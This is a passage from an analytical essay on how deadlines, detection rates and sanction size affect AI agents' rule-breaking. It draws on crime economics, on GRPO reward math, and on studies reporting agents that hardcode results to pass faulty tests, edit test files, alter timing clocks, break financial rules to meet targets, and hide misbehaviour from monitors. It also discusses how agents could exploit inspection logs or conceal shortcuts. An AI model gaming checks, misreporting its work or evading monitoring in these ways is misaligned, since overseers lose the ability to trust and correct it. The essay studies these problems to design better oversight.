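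This is surprising, because these two models had most often cited the risk of getting caught or of damaging their standing when they refused shortcuts in the first study. Evidence on the certainty of punishment suggests that a higher perceived risk of getting caught deters people. In the condition *ck* > *pF*, the notice raised only *p*, the probability of detection, and mentioned no sanction. An agent that expects the auditor to approve, or expects no consequences if it is caught, has no reason to change its behavior.

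### One added instruction

After the main runs, the researchers added an instruction for cases where a test contradicts the specification. It told the agent to give the specification priority, leave the test failing and explain the conflict, and said that this outcome was acceptable. No model cheated in 280 more episodes with all seven models, so a history of failure and criticism no longer made any difference. The two Claude models, which had never cheated in the main runs either, account for 80 of these episodes. The other five had cheated in 88% of the matching episodes without the instruction.

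This is the strongest evidence that unclear instructions cause violations. The original prompt made passing the tests the condition for success but gave no instructions for when the tests conflicted with the specification. The agent edited the test file, which the prompt plainly forbade, in only 27 of the 467 cheating episodes. In the rest, it changed its own code to satisfy the faulty test, which an agent could defend as a reasonable reading of conflicting instructions.

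But confusion alone does not explain the cheating. Two AI models, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol itself, reviewed the episodes without seeing which model had produced them. Both found that the agent had recognized the conflict in 97% of the episodes. In 34%, it described its own approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating. It clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 30%. An agent that honestly thought it was following the better reading would have had little reason to leave the conflict out.

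The added instruction also ranked the two demands, told the agent not to fit its code to the faulty test, and allowed it to report failure honestly. Any one of these might have been enough. Permission to report failure resembles the honest exit that makes stopping worthwhile for an agent when only a shortcut can succeed. The researchers also knew exactly which conflict the agents would face, whereas someone who deploys an agent usually has to guess.

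A clear rule does not always stop models from taking a prohibited shortcut. *PropensityBench* explicitly prohibited the dangerous tool and warned of its consequences, but the models still used it in almost half of the scenarios. It also repeatedly pressured the models to complete the task, whereas Ozer and Nti's instruction allowed them to leave it incomplete. Because *PropensityBench* also tested older models than Ozer and Nti did, it is unclear which difference mattered more.

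The forbidden tool's name also affected the *PropensityBench* results. When the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name, average misuse rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, even though the prohibition and warnings stayed the same. For OpenAI's o4-mini, misuse rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Some models apparently avoided the tool largely because its name sounded dangerous.

### Targets that compliance cannot meet

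If agents break rules mainly because their tasks are blocked, an agent under growing pressure should keep to the rules as long as it can still succeed that way. The clearest test comes from *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026), which had eight models make financial decisions in simulated economies. The agents had to meet performance targets rather than deadlines, but either can be set so that only an agent that breaks the rules can meet it.

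In one task, an agent set wages for 30 periods. The legal minimum was 2,320 yuan, and a labor-cost target became stricter every ten periods. No model broke the law in the first 20 periods, even though the target tightened after the first ten. In the last ten, the target fell to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum, and five of the eight models paid illegal wages in 47% to 100% of their decisions.

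The change was even sharper in an investment task, where agents had to earn a target return without putting too much money into one asset. None exceeded the limit in the first ten periods. Once no permitted trade could reach the target, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%. In both tasks, agents whose target stayed the same never broke the rule.

Ling and colleagues attribute the violations to pressure from the target, since nothing else differed between the two groups. But raising the target also made it impossible to meet by permitted means. The middle stage of the wage task helps separate these explanations. Its target was stricter than before but could still be met legally, and no model broke the rule. The theory predicts the same pattern for a deadline, which adds nothing to the gain from a shortcut until there is too little time to finish by permitted means.

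The two tasks also show that a model's willingness to break rules can vary from task to task. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 never paid an illegal wage, but once the investment target was out of reach, they exceeded the limit in 90% to 100% of their decisions. A model that follows one rule in testing may therefore still break another.

In a separate set of single decisions, the researchers gave the agents a performance goal, and no one asked them to break a rule. The models still broke rules in 10.1% to 29.5% of their actions. In decisions about the investment limit, two of the eight models exceeded it more than 90% of the time when pursuing a return on their own, but all eight refused when a user explicitly asked them to. Tests that only check whether models obey bad requests would miss this behavior.

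A small coding experiment found the same kind of threshold using time limits. Four models had to write a program that sorted up to 10,000 numbers within one of four time limits. No model cheated under the two achievable limits. The other two were too short for any honest program in the required language. Under these, GPT-5 mini cheated in all 12 runs, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10 each, and Llama 4 Maverick in 2. Some agents raised the limit in the test file, some stored the sorted lists in advance, and some slowed down the clock that timed the program.

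The experiment ran each combination of conditions only once per model, and its results depended on the wording of the prompts. With less dramatic wording, Claude Opus 4 cheated in 1 of 36 runs, down from 10 of 24, while Llama cheated more often. The time limit applied to the finished program. The agents had unlimited time to work, so the experiment tested their response to an impossible requirement rather than to time pressure.

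### Cheating on tasks that are possible

Agents also cheat when they could make honest progress, so blocked tasks cannot be the whole explanation. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, described models that tried to raise their scores on software and AI research tasks by changing the tests or the scoring code, often successfully. METR had tried the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make sure the instructions were clear, so misunderstanding is a less likely explanation.

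In one of METR's tasks, the agent had to speed up a program that trains an AI model, while leaving the trained model almost unchanged. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* points out that the agent can exploit an obvious loophole by copying the finished model, which takes almost no time, instead of running the training. It reports that METR found cheating in almost 100% of attempts.

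*Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* describes similar behavior on realistic problems in which agents have to make existing software faster. Leading models sometimes exploited the system that measured their results instead of improving the code. The problems were difficult but solvable.

These tasks resemble a step cost in one way, since every second cut from the program's running time improved the score. The shortcut cut far more seconds than honest work could. But the agents lost nothing by working slowly, and no version of the same task rewarded something other than speed. The agents may therefore have cheated to get a high score, whatever it measured. METR's other examples suggest this, since some involve tasks that were not about speed.

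### Tests of deadlines alone

Some researchers have varied deadlines more carefully, but they measured outcomes other than rule-breaking. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), language models negotiated with each other under a real time limit. One group learned the limit only at the start, another saw the remaining seconds at every turn, and a third saw a short reminder that the deadline was approaching, with no figure. The models reached the most agreements with the reminder, fewer with the countdown, and the fewest when they learned the limit only at the start.

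The reminder gave no information about the time left, so urgent language influenced these agents more than the time itself. If the same is true of rule-breaking, a designer could reduce violations by removing urgent phrases from prompts, even without extending any deadline. The two effects cannot be separated in experiments like *PropensityBench*, where messages become more urgent as the deadline gets closer.

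Agents may also be poor at judging how long their own work takes. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can estimate and control their running time, notes that earlier agents kept failing at timing tasks even with timestamps. An agent that misjudges time might stay on the permitted route because it doesn't realize the route will take too long, or take a shortcut it doesn't need because it wrongly believes it is running late.

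*Late but Valuable* (November 2026) lists several other recent studies of models working under deadlines. They cover reasoning quality, response length or the time limits themselves. One found that reasoning models under time pressure can stop thinking too early and give a wrong answer. Stopping early could also lead an agent to skip a required check, but the study was about wrong answers, not broken rules. No published experiment appears to have changed only the deadline and counted the rule violations.

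### An experiment that would separate the causes

Current evidence only partly supports the idea that time pressure makes agents break rules. Many agents break rules when they cannot succeed otherwise, and a deadline too short to meet within the rules puts them in that situation. Repeated failure and criticism probably make some models more likely to break rules. There is no good evidence that a short deadline makes agents break more rules when they could still meet it without doing so.

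A better experiment would start with a task that the agent can finish without breaking the rules. Suppose a software agent needs ten tool calls to finish a job, including six for a required security check. The instructions clearly forbid skipping the check, and a counter shows how many calls remain, so the agent does not have to estimate time. The researchers could then change one condition at a time.

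| Comparison | Possible cause it tests |
|---|---|
| A limit of 40 calls or 11 | Little time to spare, although compliance is still possible |
| A limit of 11 calls or 8 | No time to comply |
| A charge for every call or no charge, with a limit of 40 | A step cost |
| An urgent message or a neutral one, with a limit of 40 | Urgent language |
| Several tool errors or none, with enough calls to recover | Repeated failure |
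| A statement that the check takes priority over finishing, or no such statement, with a limit of 8 | Unclear instructions |

If the agents behaved like a reward-maximizing agent that is certain of its route, they would break rules equally often at limits of 40 and 11, and much more often at 8. If they broke rules more often at 11 than at 40, that would mean tight deadlines cause violations even when they leave enough time, perhaps because the agents allow extra time for errors. Extending deadlines beyond the bare minimum would then be worthwhile.

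The researchers would have to analyze each model separately, since an average over the seven models in Ozer and Nti's study would describe none of them well. They would need about 200 episodes per condition for each model to reliably detect an increase in violations from 10% to 20%. This is affordable, since Ozer and Nti's 600 registered episodes cost $14.23 in total, although longer tasks would cost more.

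## Can a heavier sanction make up for weaker detection?

Much of the evidence on crime and speeding suggests that heavier sanctions often fail to make up for weak detection, though they are the cheapest response to it. Becker's argument implies that they should work, because a risk-neutral offender cares only about the expected sanction, *pF*. That argument holds for an agent that knows the odds of detection and can't change them, but many agents have to learn the odds from experience, and some can lower them by hiding.

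Suppose that an agent in Absent Supervisor cannot see the supervisor and gains 6 points from the shortcut. The designer could impose a frequent sanction, which takes 20 points for half of all shortcuts, or a rare one, which takes 10,000 points for one shortcut in a thousand. Under either sanction, the agent loses an average of 10 points per shortcut, so it complies if it is risk-neutral and knows the odds.

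### Attitudes to risk

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, *U*, which gives the value a person places on each amount of money. A person is risk-averse if each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before, and risk-seeking if it is worth more. The table compares two fines, each costing $10 on average, for an offender who has $100.

| Offender | Utility of $*x* | Average utility, 50% chance of a $20 fine | Average utility, 10% chance of a $100 fine |
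|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | √*x* | 9.47 | 9.00 |
| Risk-neutral | *x* | 90 | 90 |
| Risk-seeking | *x*² | 8,200 | 9,000 |

The rare, large fine is worse for the risk-averse offender, and the frequent, small one is worse for the risk-seeking offender.

Becker turned this around to infer offenders' attitudes from their behavior. Let *Y* be an offender's income, including the proceeds of the crime. The expected utility of offending is

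(1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*) + *pU*(*Y* − *F*)

Raising *p* by 1% lowers this by 1% of *p*[*U*(*Y*) − *U*(*Y* − *F*)]. Raising *F* by 1% lowers it by about 1% of *pFU*′(*Y* − *F*), where *U*′ is the value of one more dollar. Certainty therefore deters more than severity if

[*U*(*Y*) − *U*(*Y* − *F*)]/*F* > *U*′(*Y* − *F*)

The left side is the average value of the dollars that the fine takes away, and the right side is the value of a dollar to someone who has already paid the fine. The left side is larger only if each additional dollar becomes more valuable as a person gets richer, which is the definition of risk-seeking. So if judges are right that certainty deters more than severity, offenders in this model must be risk-seeking.

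An agent that maximizes average reward is risk-neutral, so neither kind of sanction has an advantage. A designer could make the agent risk-averse, and the rare sanction would then deter it more. For example, an agent that judged the shortcut by the average of its worst tenth of outcomes would value it at −14 under the frequent sanction and −94 under the rare one. But the agent would have to know about the rare sanction to include it in that average.

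### When detection also takes away the gain

Many economists doubted that offenders like risk when most other people avoid it, and they looked for other reasons why certainty might matter more. One is that people give less weight to distant years, so doubling a prison sentence less than doubles its deterrent effect. Mungan and Klick (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences*, offer an explanation that also works for fines. Becker's model assumes that offenders keep their gains even when caught. If they instead lose a share *a* of the gain, the shortcut pays when

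*ck* > *p*(*F* + *a* × *ck*)

As with the informal consequences of an arrest, a higher chance of getting caught makes a thief more likely both to lose the stolen money and to pay the fine, while a larger fine increases only the second loss. Suppose a thief takes $100 and has a 25% chance of having to return it and pay a $100 fine. The theft is worth $50 on average. Doubling the fine would reduce that to $25, but doubling the chance of getting caught would reduce it to zero. Even a somewhat risk-averse thief could therefore respond more to a higher chance of getting caught than to a proportionally larger fine.

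Police can also stop a crime before the offender gains anything. Mungan and Klick show that this favors certainty only if the measures that lead to more punishment also foil more attempts, and they think this is likely. They suggest a test of the forfeiture explanation. If it is correct, extra police should cause a larger drop in theft of goods that the thief has to sell than in theft of cash, which the thief can spend immediately.

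A designer can take away an artificial agent's gain from a shortcut by making it redo the task. In Absent Supervisor, an agent sent back to the start after a three-step shortcut would then take the nine-step permitted route and finish with 38 points, compared with 41 for complying from the beginning. On its own, this would deter the shortcut only if the probability of detection were above 67%. Combined with the usual sanction of 30, it would lower the break-even probability from 20% to about 15%. For a risk-neutral agent, this is the same as raising the sanction from 30 to 39.

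### How long it takes to learn about a rare sanction

An agent that learns by trial and error can go a long time without receiving a rare sanction. If each shortcut has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being punished, there is about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that 100 shortcuts all go unpunished.

A few sanctions would not be enough to learn the average either. After *N* shortcuts, the typical error in the agent's estimate of the average sanction is

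*F*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

The average sanction of 10 exceeds the gain by 4 points. To reduce the typical error to half that margin, the agent needs 25 shortcuts under the frequent sanction and about 25,000 under the rare one. If the designer keeps *pF* constant, the number of shortcuts needed is proportional to (1 − *p*)/*p*, so when *p* is small, cutting it to a tenth makes learning take about ten times as long. This delay matters most for an agent that learns while doing real work rather than in a simulator.

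Many learning agents also forget. They commonly keep an estimate of each option's value and, after every attempt, move it a fixed fraction of the way toward the latest outcome. Suppose the fraction is 10%, and the agent values the shortcut at 6 points more than the permitted route. A sanction of 10,000 would lower that difference to −994. If the agent still tries the shortcut occasionally to explore, each unpunished attempt raises its estimate again, and after 49 of them the agent values the shortcut more than complying. The chance of another sanction during those attempts is about 5%. Making the sanction 100 times larger would less than double the number of unpunished attempts needed, to 93.

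### People who learn from experience

People also tend to neglect rare penalties when they learn about them through experience. *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement* (Erev, Ingram and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which people chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most preferred the gamble, although it lost more on average.

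One explanation is that people rely on a small sample of past experiences. Someone who recalls five outcomes of the gamble has a 59% chance of recalling no loss at all. Erev and colleagues built this idea into a simulation in which groups of four virtual agents chose 200 times whether to obey a rule or save 2 points by breaking it. The researchers varied the probability of detection and adjusted the fine to keep the expected fine at 3. An enforcer punished every violation it detected, up to a fixed number.

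| Probability of detection | Fine | Share of choices that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 54% |
| 30% | 10 | 29% |
| 70% | 4.3 | 16% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 11% |

A risk-neutral agent that knew the odds of being caught would have obeyed the rule in all four cases, at least while the punishments lasted. But the agents that learned from experience broke it about five times as often when detection was rare.

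Experiments with people found a similar pattern. In four studies with 816 participants in total, frequent inspections with small fines prevented more violations than rare inspections with large fines, even though the expected fine was the same. The advantage was larger when the rare inspections were rarer, and it disappeared when inspections were moderately common. According to *High-Tech Future*, an article about this research, frequent inspections also worked better when participants knew the size of the fine in advance but not how often inspections happened. These results suggest that heavier sanctions can make up for somewhat less frequent detection while detection is still fairly common, but not when it becomes very rare.

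*Speeding and Rare Events* (2021) applies the argument to Danish roads. It recommends small, frequent fines because drivers tend to assume that rare events won't happen to them, and because high fines make people distrust the authorities. The article has no data of its own, but its advice fits Dušek and Traxler's finding that getting a ticket changed drivers' behavior while a higher fine added little.

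The effect arises partly because people don't understand which action causes the penalty. In *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2025), 267 people played a game in which they earned points by clicking on two planets. Clicking on one of them could attract pirates who stole points. Each click on that planet gave some players a 40% chance of losing 10% of their points, and others a 10% chance of losing 40%. Players who faced the frequent, mild losses avoided the dangerous planet more.

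Even so, only 70 of the 267 players learned to avoid it from experience. When the researchers then explained which planet attracted the pirates, another 126 switched to the safe one. The remaining 71 passed a test on the explanation but still did not substantially avoid the planet that attracted pirates. Information can therefore replace much of the experience that people miss when sanctions are rare, but not for everyone. The same may be true of AI agents, since a notice about an auditor changed the behavior of only some models.

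### How to spend a limited number of punishments

Sometimes an enforcer can detect more violations than it can punish. Erev and colleagues studied this situation with 80 students in groups of four. In each of 200 rounds, each student pressed one of two unmarked buttons. One always gave 1 point. The other, which stood for breaking a rule, gave 3 points, or nothing if the computer punished the choice. The students knew none of this at the start.

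In some groups, the computer punished one violation per round. In others, it punished every violation until it had punished 200. The penalty was the same, but students broke the rule in 67% of their choices when one violation was punished per round and 8% when every early violation was. Punishing every early violation also took fewer punishments, an average of 56 per group compared with more than 190, because students stopped breaking the rule before the 200 punishments ran out.

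The researchers also tried this in seven university courses, each of which held its exam in two rooms. In one room, supervisors waited 50 minutes before drawing up a seating plan, which left them free to give mild warnings to the first students who tried to cheat. Students in that room reported less cheating in all seven courses, although the study did not measure cheating directly.

For human offenders, punishing every violation can be too expensive even when detection is cheap. Perry, Erev and Haruvy (2002), in *Frequent probabilistic punishment in law enforcement*, propose replacing immediate punishment with a "bad lottery" that immediately notifies offenders that someone has spotted the violation. A designer of AI agents rarely needs this compromise, because deducting reward costs nothing. If software can detect every shortcut, the designer can deduct 10 points for each one instead of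 10,000 points for one in a thousand. If detection requires expensive human review, the designer can still save effort by reviewing more of an agent's early work, when it is learning whether violations increase its reward.

### Clipped rewards

A training program may also shrink a sanction before the agent learns from it. Very large rewards and penalties can make learning unstable, so developers sometimes clip them, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. If the largest penalty allowed is *M*, the expected sanction cannot exceed *pM*, however large *F* is.

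Clipping every reward in Absent Supervisor to between −1 and 1 would remove the sanction. An ordinary step gives a reward of −1. Stepping on the yellow tile under supervision gives −31, which clipping changes to −1, the same as an ordinary step. The final step to the goal gives 49, which becomes 1. The permitted route then returns −7 and the shortcut returns −1, whether or not the supervisor is present, so the agent would take the shortcut even under constant supervision.

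The designer could avoid this by dividing all rewards by 50 before clipping. The original sanction of 30 would then fit within the range, but a sanction of 10,000 would be clipped to the equivalent of about 50 points on the original scale. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sanctioned, the expected sanction would be only about 0.05 points, compared with a gain of 6. Dividing by 10,001 instead would preserve the larger sanction, but the 6-point difference between the routes would shrink to 0.0006 and could be hard to learn from.

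### Rewards compared within a group

Developers often train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task:

1. The model makes *n* attempts.
2. The program calculates the mean and standard deviation of their rewards.
3. It gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation.
4. It makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and attempts with negative advantages less likely.

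The division in step 3 can remove the size of a sanction entirely. As an illustration, suppose that all *n* attempts would have earned the same reward, but one receives a sanction of *F*. The mean falls by *F*/*n*, so the sanctioned attempt is *F*(*n* − 1)/*n* below it. The standard deviation is *F*√(*n* − 1)/*n*. Dividing one by the other gives the sanctioned attempt an advantage of

−√(*n* − 1)

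*F* cancels out, so in a group of four the sanctioned attempt gets an advantage of about −1.73 whether the sanction is 20 points or 10,000. The other three attempts each get about +0.58. If all four took the shortcut, their advantages add up to zero, so there is no net pressure to take the shortcut less often.

To compare the two sanctions, suppose each group has two attempts that take the permitted route and two that take the shortcut. The table gives the combined advantage of the two shortcuts. A positive number means training makes the shortcut more likely.

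| Shortcuts sanctioned in the group | Sanction of 20 | Sanction of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | +2 |
| One | −0.54 | −1.15 |
| Both | −2 | −2 |
| Average over many groups | −0.27 (certainty 50%) | +1.99 (certainty 0.1%) |

The model learns to comply under the frequent sanction but to take the shortcut under the rare one, even though both subtract 10 points on average. Making the rare sanction larger would not help, because in these groups no sanction of any size would discourage the shortcut on average unless the chance of receiving it were above about 37%.

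This result depends on dividing by the standard deviation. If the program only subtracted the mean, the combined advantage would average −4 under both sanctions. The rare sanction would then work in the long run, but it would still have no effect until it was first applied. The mix of attempts in a group also changes as the model learns, so the 37% figure does not apply to training as a whole.

### Language models that never try the permitted route

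In June 2026, Çağatan and Zhao published experiments in which they trained language models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters in Absent Supervisor. They used GRPO with groups of four attempts. Rewards rose quickly, but mostly because the models learned to reach the goal by the short path.

An agent that crosses the yellow tile in every episode gets an average reward of 32 and a hidden performance of 17. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with a reward of about 25 and a hidden performance of about 10, as one would expect from an agent that always crosses the tile and wastes a few steps. The sanction apparently did not deter these models even when the supervisor was present, although it was then certain and five times the gain.

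Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models didn't explore because they were already too competent at the start. They could read the map and head straight for the goal, so they settled on the short path before trying the long, permitted one. With no example of the permitted path in the group, training could not reinforce it.

The largest model seems to have done better than this account suggests. It reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden performance of about 25 before the researchers stopped training to save money. If the supervisor was present in half of the episodes, an agent that always crossed the tile could not get these averages. They match an agent that goes around the tile in about two-thirds of supervised episodes and crosses it in all other episodes.

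The researchers tried several remedies. Comparing individual steps as well as whole attempts made no difference, and neither did showing the model more of its own history. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut. A small bonus for varied output had no effect, and a larger one made the model incoherent.

In another environment, some models learned to walk into the water surrounding an island. This ended the episode quickly, so they incurred fewer step penalties than if they had wandered around without finding the goal. GRPO therefore reinforced walking into the water, even though it also failed to reach the goal.

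The prompts described the grid and the actions but did not mention the goal, the rewards or any rule. The models could learn that the tile was forbidden only from the sanction. The experiments therefore test how well sanctions teach a rule, but do not show that the models would knowingly break one. The sanction also stayed at 30 throughout, so the experiments do not directly compare certainty with severity.

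### A warning without a size

Gallego tested whether language models could learn a rule from a signal that has no severity. In Absent Supervisor, a model planned its moves and saw its reward. If it crossed the yellow tile without a supervisor, it also received a warning that this step had been dangerous. After every three episodes, the model wrote new rules for itself based on what had happened. Each run lasted three rounds, or only nine episodes.

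Gemini 3 Flash finished with the ideal hidden performance of 41 in all three runs with the warnings and in two of three without them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never got above 17 without the warnings. With them, its median was 25 and its range was 17 to 41 according to the results table, although the paper's text reports 41 for both models. The warnings therefore helped, but less consistently than the text suggests.

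In successful runs, a model could write a general rule, such as never to step on the tile whatever the reward, without needing thousands of attempts to work out an average. This may make language models less dependent on frequent sanctions than agents that learn only from rewards. But the warning followed every unsupervised violation, so the experiment does not show what happens when detection is rare. Gallego suspects that missed violations would do more harm than false alarms, because they leave blind spots.

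In this environment, Claude's hidden performance fell from 41 to 17 when the researcher added false warnings to at least 20% of safe steps. Gallego attributes this to the subtlety of the rule, but the length of the routes may also have contributed. At a false alarm rate of 20%, the nine steps of the permitted route trigger an average of 1.8 warnings, while the unsupervised shortcut triggers only 1.4, including one real warning. Above a rate of about 14%, the permitted route triggers more warnings than the shortcut, so false alarms work like an extra step cost.

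### When a heavier sanction leads to fewer inspections

A heavier sanction can also make detection less certain. Suppose a monitor loses 2 points for each task it inspects and 20 for each violation it fails to detect. Inspections are worthwhile only if more than 10% of tasks contain a violation. The agents gain 6 points from a violation and lose 30 if it is detected, so they comply if the monitor inspects more than 20% of tasks.

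If the agents always complied, the monitor would stop inspecting, and the agents would start breaking the rule again. In the stable outcome, agents violate the rule in 10% of tasks and the monitor inspects 20%. Doubling the sanction to 60 would allow the monitor to inspect only 10% of tasks. But the violation rate would remain at 10%, because a lower rate would give the monitor no reason to inspect.

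*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) analyzes a richer version in which opportunities for violations come and go. For example, criminals may discover a security flaw that later gets fixed. The monitor learns about these opportunities only from the violations it catches. If it inspects only when the immediate benefit justifies the cost, heavier sanctions again fail to reduce violations.

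The result changes if the monitor also values learning about future risks from inspections. It then keeps inspecting even when the immediate benefit is slightly too small to justify an inspection. Because the agents expect these extra inspections, they commit fewer violations, and a heavier sanction reduces violations further. A heavier sanction therefore works better alongside continued monitoring than as a replacement for it.

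This advantage disappears if the agents can see the monitor's records. They can then work out how worried the monitor is at any moment and adjust their behavior, so the monitor does no better than if it had ignored the data. An AI agent with access to logs of past inspections might be able to do the same.

Che and colleagues assume that the monitor cannot commit to an inspection rate. If it could, inspecting slightly more often than the break-even rate would deter every violation, and a heavier sanction would lower that rate. A developer can commit by programming random inspections in advance, but has to resist cutting them when they stop turning up violations.

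### Severity and hiding

A heavier sanction also increases the incentive to avoid detection. The economist Arun Malik showed in 1990 that if offenders can spend resources on avoiding detection, the best fine may be lower than the maximum. This weakens Becker's case for making fines as large as possible.

Let hiding a shortcut take *h* extra steps and reduce the certainty of detection from *p* to *p*′. An agent that takes the shortcut does better to hide it if

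(*p* − *p*′)*F* > *ch*

Suppose that half of all shortcuts in Absent Supervisor are normally detected, and that an agent can reduce this to 1% by taking four extra steps. The agent still gains 2 points from the shortcut after subtracting the points it loses by hiding it.

| Sanction | Average gain, open shortcut | Average gain, hidden shortcut | Agent's best choice | Violations detected per 100 tasks |
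|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.95 | Open shortcut | 50 |
| 30 | −9 | 1.7 | Hidden shortcut | 1 |
| 300 | −144 | −1 | Permitted route | 0 |

Raising the sanction from 5 to 30 reduces detected violations by 98%, although the agent still breaks the rule every time. A sanction above 200 would deter the hidden shortcut as well. But if hiding made detection impossible, no sanction would be large enough. The designer would then have to make hiding cost more than the 6 points the shortcut saves, or find another way to detect the shortcut.

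When training penalized signs of misbehavior, some AI models learned to hide those signs and continued to misbehave. If recorded violations fall after the sanction is increased, that is therefore weak evidence of compliance. To distinguish compliance from concealment, the designer could examine a small random sample of tasks much more thoroughly than routine inspections do.
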